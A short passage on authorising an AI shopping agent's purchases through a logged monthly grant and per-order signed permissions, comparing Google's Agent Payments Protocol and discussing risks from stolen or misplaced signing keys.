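Logging only the monthly grant would keep most of the saving. The agent would sign a short-lived permission for each order with its own key, and Northside would check that permission against the logged grant. Apple's newer iMessage protocol uses a similar chain of keys. Payment systems have begun to use suitable records. According to *Provable Authority*, Google's Agent Payments Protocol expresses a user's authorisation as a signed mandate, tied by a hash to the contents of the transaction.

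The platform must not hold the key that signs these permissions, or an intruder there could issue them without adding anything to the log. Someone who stole the agent's key could also place orders under Alice's real grant, and the log would look normal. Only the terms of that grant would limit the damage, so the grant should set a monthly spending limit as well as the $500 limit per order.
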